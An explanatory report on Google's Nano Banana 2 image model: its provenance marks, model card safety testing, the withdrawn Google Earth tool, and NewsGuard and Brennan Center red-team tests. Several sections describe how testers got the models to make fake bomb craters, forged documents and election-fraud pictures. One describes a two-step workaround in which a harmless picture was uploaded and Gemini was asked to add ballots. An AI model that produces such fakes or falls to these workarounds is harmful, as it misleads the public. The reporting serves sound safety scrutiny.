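It doesn't identify the model either. When PolitiFact used Gemini to check a fake election picture in June 2026, the result showed only that Google AI had edited or generated it. This is one reason reports of misuse often can't specify whether a picture came from Nano Banana 2, Pro or another Google model.

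According to Google, the watermark usually survives resizing, recoloring and compression, although many alterations together can make it undetectable. Very simple pictures and very small edits may not carry a detectable watermark. Google's help page has no figures for how often the detector misses a watermark or reports one that isn't there.

### Content Credentials: a signed record in the file

The other mark is a record, stored in the file alongside the picture, of how the file was made and edited. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Google announced these records for Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, and Nano Banana 2 had them from its launch.

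Google signs each record cryptographically. Its software computes a short code from the picture and the record, then signs the code with a secret key. A checking program can use Google's public key to confirm that the code still matches. If someone has changed the picture without updating the record, the code won't match.

Google Cloud warns that a valid record doesn't mean a picture shows something real. An AI picture of a burning refinery passes the check if its record correctly labels it as AI-made. The signature identifies the company that vouches for the record, and the viewer must still decide whether to trust that company.

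Content Credentials give a viewer more information than SynthID does, but they are easier to lose. An edit in a program that doesn't support the standard makes the check fail. A screenshot is a new file, so it lacks the original's record.

### What a missing mark proves

Pictures from the Gemini app also used to carry a visible Gemini logo in one corner. The three marks differ in how much they survive:

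| Mark | Survives | What its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini logo | Copying and screenshots, but not cropping | Almost nothing |
| SynthID | Usually resizing, recoloring, compression and screenshots | Google's AI probably didn't make the picture, unless someone altered it heavily |
| Content Credentials | Edits in programs that support the standard | Very little |

Google's help page says that if the detector finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI didn't make or edit the picture. This is too strong, because the same page also says that alterations and very small edits can leave a picture without a detectable watermark.

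A picture without any marks could also come from another company's model. Google (2026) announced in May that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs would adopt SynthID, as Nvidia had earlier. OpenAI is adding it to its images along with Content Credentials. But Gemini detects only watermarks from Google's own tools, so it can miss a fake made with ChatGPT even if it carries a SynthID watermark. OpenAI has previewed a separate tool for checking its pictures.

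A missing watermark does not show that a picture is genuine. Content Credentials can help if the camera adds them when it takes the photo, as Google's Pixel 10 phone does, according to daily.dev. Most photos already in circulation don't have them.

### How many people check

In the launch post, Raisinghani reported that people had used the SynthID check in the Gemini app more than 20 million times since November 2025, or roughly 200,000 times a day. These uses all came before Nano Banana 2's release and include checks of video and audio. The figure doesn't show how many fakes people found or how often the tool's answers were correct.

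By May the total had reached 50 million checks, according to daily.dev. That month, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. Even if every check had covered a different watermarked item, people would have checked only about one in 2,000.

Raisinghani also promised that the Gemini app would soon read Content Credentials. Google began rolling out the feature on May 19, nearly 12 weeks after the launch, and said that Search and Chrome would get it in the following months. In August, Google's help page listed the check as available on the web and Android but still coming soon to iPhones and iPads.

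The app reads only records that follow version 2.2 or later of the standard and come from products on C2PA's approved list. It ignores records stored online instead of in the file.

### Safety testing in the model card

The marks identify a picture after someone has made it. Google also tries to stop the model from making certain pictures at all. In the model card, Google DeepMind lists six kinds of content that its policies aim to prevent:

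- sexual abuse or exploitation of children;
- hate speech;
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for real-world harm;
- harassment;
- sexually explicit content;
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

The list doesn't mention fake news photographs, forged documents or pictures that put a real person in an invented scene. Google does forbid misinformation and misleading activities in its general policy on the use of generative AI, which the card cites, but a rule for users doesn't prevent the model from making such images.

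Google tested the model automatically and with human raters during and after training. Specialist teams also red-teamed it by hand. Evaluators from outside the development team ran further tests, and Google held ethics and safety reviews before the release. The card doesn't state whether any evaluators came from outside Google.

Google's safeguards start with filtering some material out of the training data. Google then trains the model on examples of desired behavior and on feedback from people and an automated critic. Each product can also have its own filters, so one Google product may block a request that another accepts, even though both use the same model.

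The card doesn't report how often the model produced harmful output or refused prohibited requests, how often the red teams succeeded, or how often the filters blocked harmless requests. Readers can use it to compare Nano Banana 2 with Pro on picture quality, but not on safety.

### The frontier safety conclusion

Google also concludes in the card that Nano Banana 2 is unlikely to reach any of the company's Critical Capability Levels. These are thresholds at which a model's abilities could contribute to severe harm, for example by giving someone substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction or a major cyberattack.

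Google based this conclusion on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable general model at the time, rather than on a full set of tests of the image model. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached none of the thresholds, and Google judged that Nano Banana 2 would probably perform similarly. That inference is reasonable for risks that depend on expert knowledge and long chains of reasoning, since Nano Banana 2 is based on a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash.

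It provides little evidence about false or abusive pictures. A model could be far below every threshold and still draw a convincing bomb crater beside a hospital, because that doesn't require expertise in weapons. The relevant evidence would be how often the image model accepts such requests with the same filters the public encounters.

### Fake satellite pictures in Google Earth

On July 30, 2026, Google added a "create image" button to Google Earth. People could zoom in on a place and describe what they wanted to see there, and Nano Banana 2 built a picture from Google's satellite, aerial and 3D data. Google suggested using it for real estate plans or to see what Pompeii looked like before the eruption.

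Journalists and researchers tried more harmful requests. The news agency AFP made fake pictures of a Russian bomb crater, an Iranian nuclear site, an explosion in Paris and a Syrian training camp for the Islamic State group, according to The Straits Times' *'Irresponsible': Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). AFP also made a picture of a suspicious warehouse full of vans in Georgia, a US state at the center of false claims about election fraud.

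NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) describes similar results, including images of a fire on Iran's Kharg Island and a flooded US Capitol complex. Researcher Henk van Ess told NPR that he had tried four scenes, including a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and that "nothing was refused". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), an analyst placed a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one and invited readers to tell them apart.

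These quick trials tested only the filters in Google Earth, and nobody reported a refusal rate over a fixed set of prompts. Still, several people needed only a day to make pictures of events that would have been major news if real. None of the six kinds of content in the model card clearly covers a crater or a flood, which may help explain why the filters allowed the requests.

Google first defended the tool. It pointed out that every picture had a SynthID watermark, which anyone could check with Gemini or Google Lens, and said it blocked harmful topics. On July 31 Google withdrew the feature to work on "stronger guardrails". It said geospatial professionals had found the tool useful, but that people were also sharing screenshots that seemed to break its rules.

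Google added that the generated pictures never appeared in the main Google Earth view for other people, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). But a screenshot of one on social media could still mislead people who trusted it because it looked like Google Earth.

The Federation of American Scientists objected that the watermark relies on viewers to check images, and that few people will upload a shocking picture to a detector before sharing it. It also wrote that researchers had quickly disproved Google's assurance about checking images with Gemini or Lens, but it gave no error rate. Tech Brew noted that people could easily crop out the visible Gemini logo.

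Jake Godin of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public images, told NPR that the feature would also make it easier for governments to dismiss genuine satellite evidence as fake. He described an earlier case in which fake pictures of a damaged US base in Bahrain appeared to combine Google Earth images with Google AI. Real satellite images later showed that the base was damaged, but in a different way. NPR didn't name the model used to make the fakes.

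The OECD's incident monitor logged the Google Earth case in *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026), which names Nano Banana 2. An AI system wrote the entry, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view, so it adds little to the news reports.

### NewsGuard's test of Nano Banana Pro

The most systematic test of false news pictures used Nano Banana Pro. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, ran the test shortly after Pro's release and published the results in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025).

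NewsGuard selected 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025 and that a picture could plausibly support. It chose five each on health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, major brands and Russian influence operations. Analysts turned each claim into a short prompt and entered it in Gemini.

Pro produced a picture for all 30 on the first attempt. If it normally refused one in ten such prompts, it would accept 30 in a row only about 4% of the time:

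0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

The true refusal rate for prompts like these was therefore probably below 10%. But NewsGuard chose the claims itself and didn't run the same 30 on competing models, so the test doesn't show whether Pro was worse.

The results included a fake Russian passport for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and a fake CNN broadcast announcing that vaccines cause autism. All nine prompts about public figures worked. In three cases Pro added convincing details that weren't in the prompt. For a fake post by the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it added the executive's real name and an invented account handle.

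Google asked to see the pictures but gave no comment. Reporters had found Pro just as permissive a day after its launch. *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* reports that the model did not refuse requests for images of a plane flying into the twin towers, or of a man with a rifle hiding at Dealey Plaza, where President Kennedy was shot.

Nano Banana 2 might do better or worse on NewsGuard's prompts, because Google can change its filters between models. The Google Earth results give little reason to expect a large improvement. Nano Banana 2 copies supplied text almost as accurately as Pro, so it should be able to produce a similar headline or document if the filters allow it.

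Neither NewsGuard's test nor the reports on Google Earth measured how readily the models make sexualized pictures of real people. Google's rules prohibit sexually explicit content, but we can't tell how well it enforces them without a refusal rate. The evidence on copyrighted and trademarked material is also limited. NewsGuard got pictures with the Coca-Cola, Walmart and Hyundai logos but didn't set out to test protected cartoon characters.

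### Election pictures from Gemini

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested AI tools before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool produced convincing false content. The pictures included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

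The center named Gemini but not the image model the app used. Nano Banana 2 was the app's default for most of the study, which ran from February to August. When the researchers repeated their image prompts in October, Google was already moving the app to Nano Banana 2.1, so the October results may apply to the newer model.

The researchers asked Runway, another company's image tool, to show someone tampering with mail ballots. Runway drew the scene but with ordinary mail instead of ballots. They then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, which it did. A filter that considers only the latest request could easily miss this, because adding ballots to a picture sounds harmless by itself.

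By October, Gemini had also stopped putting its visible logo on the pictures. In June, PolitiFact had examined a fake picture of a Californian voter stuffing a ballot box. It had the logo in the corner, and a SynthID check then confirmed that Google AI was involved. Without the logo, viewers have less reason to run that check.

OpenAI took a stricter approach, and by October ChatGPT consistently answered the prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic pictures. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) concluded that only one of the six image generators retested had become substantially safer.

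### California's disclosure law

The California AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires AI companies to include data about an image's origin in the images they generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. Google already did both for Nano Banana 2. The model's images carried SynthID and Content Credentials from the start, and the Gemini app could check for SynthID.

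In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), the Brennan Center's Lawrence Norden pointed out a weakness in the law, which doesn't require one company's tool to read another's marks. Before August 2, the chatbots his team tested were poor at recognizing AI-generated pictures, including some they had made themselves. They sometimes matched a fake to a real event or credited it to a real photographer.

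Gemini was the only one of the chatbots that used the embedded data after the law took effect, and its answers improved. It also became more cautious, telling users what the data showed and advising them to look for other sources. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reported in October that most chatbots still weren't checking for the labels. Someone who shows a picture from Nano Banana 2 to a different company's chatbot may therefore be told it is a real photograph, even if both of Google's marks are intact.
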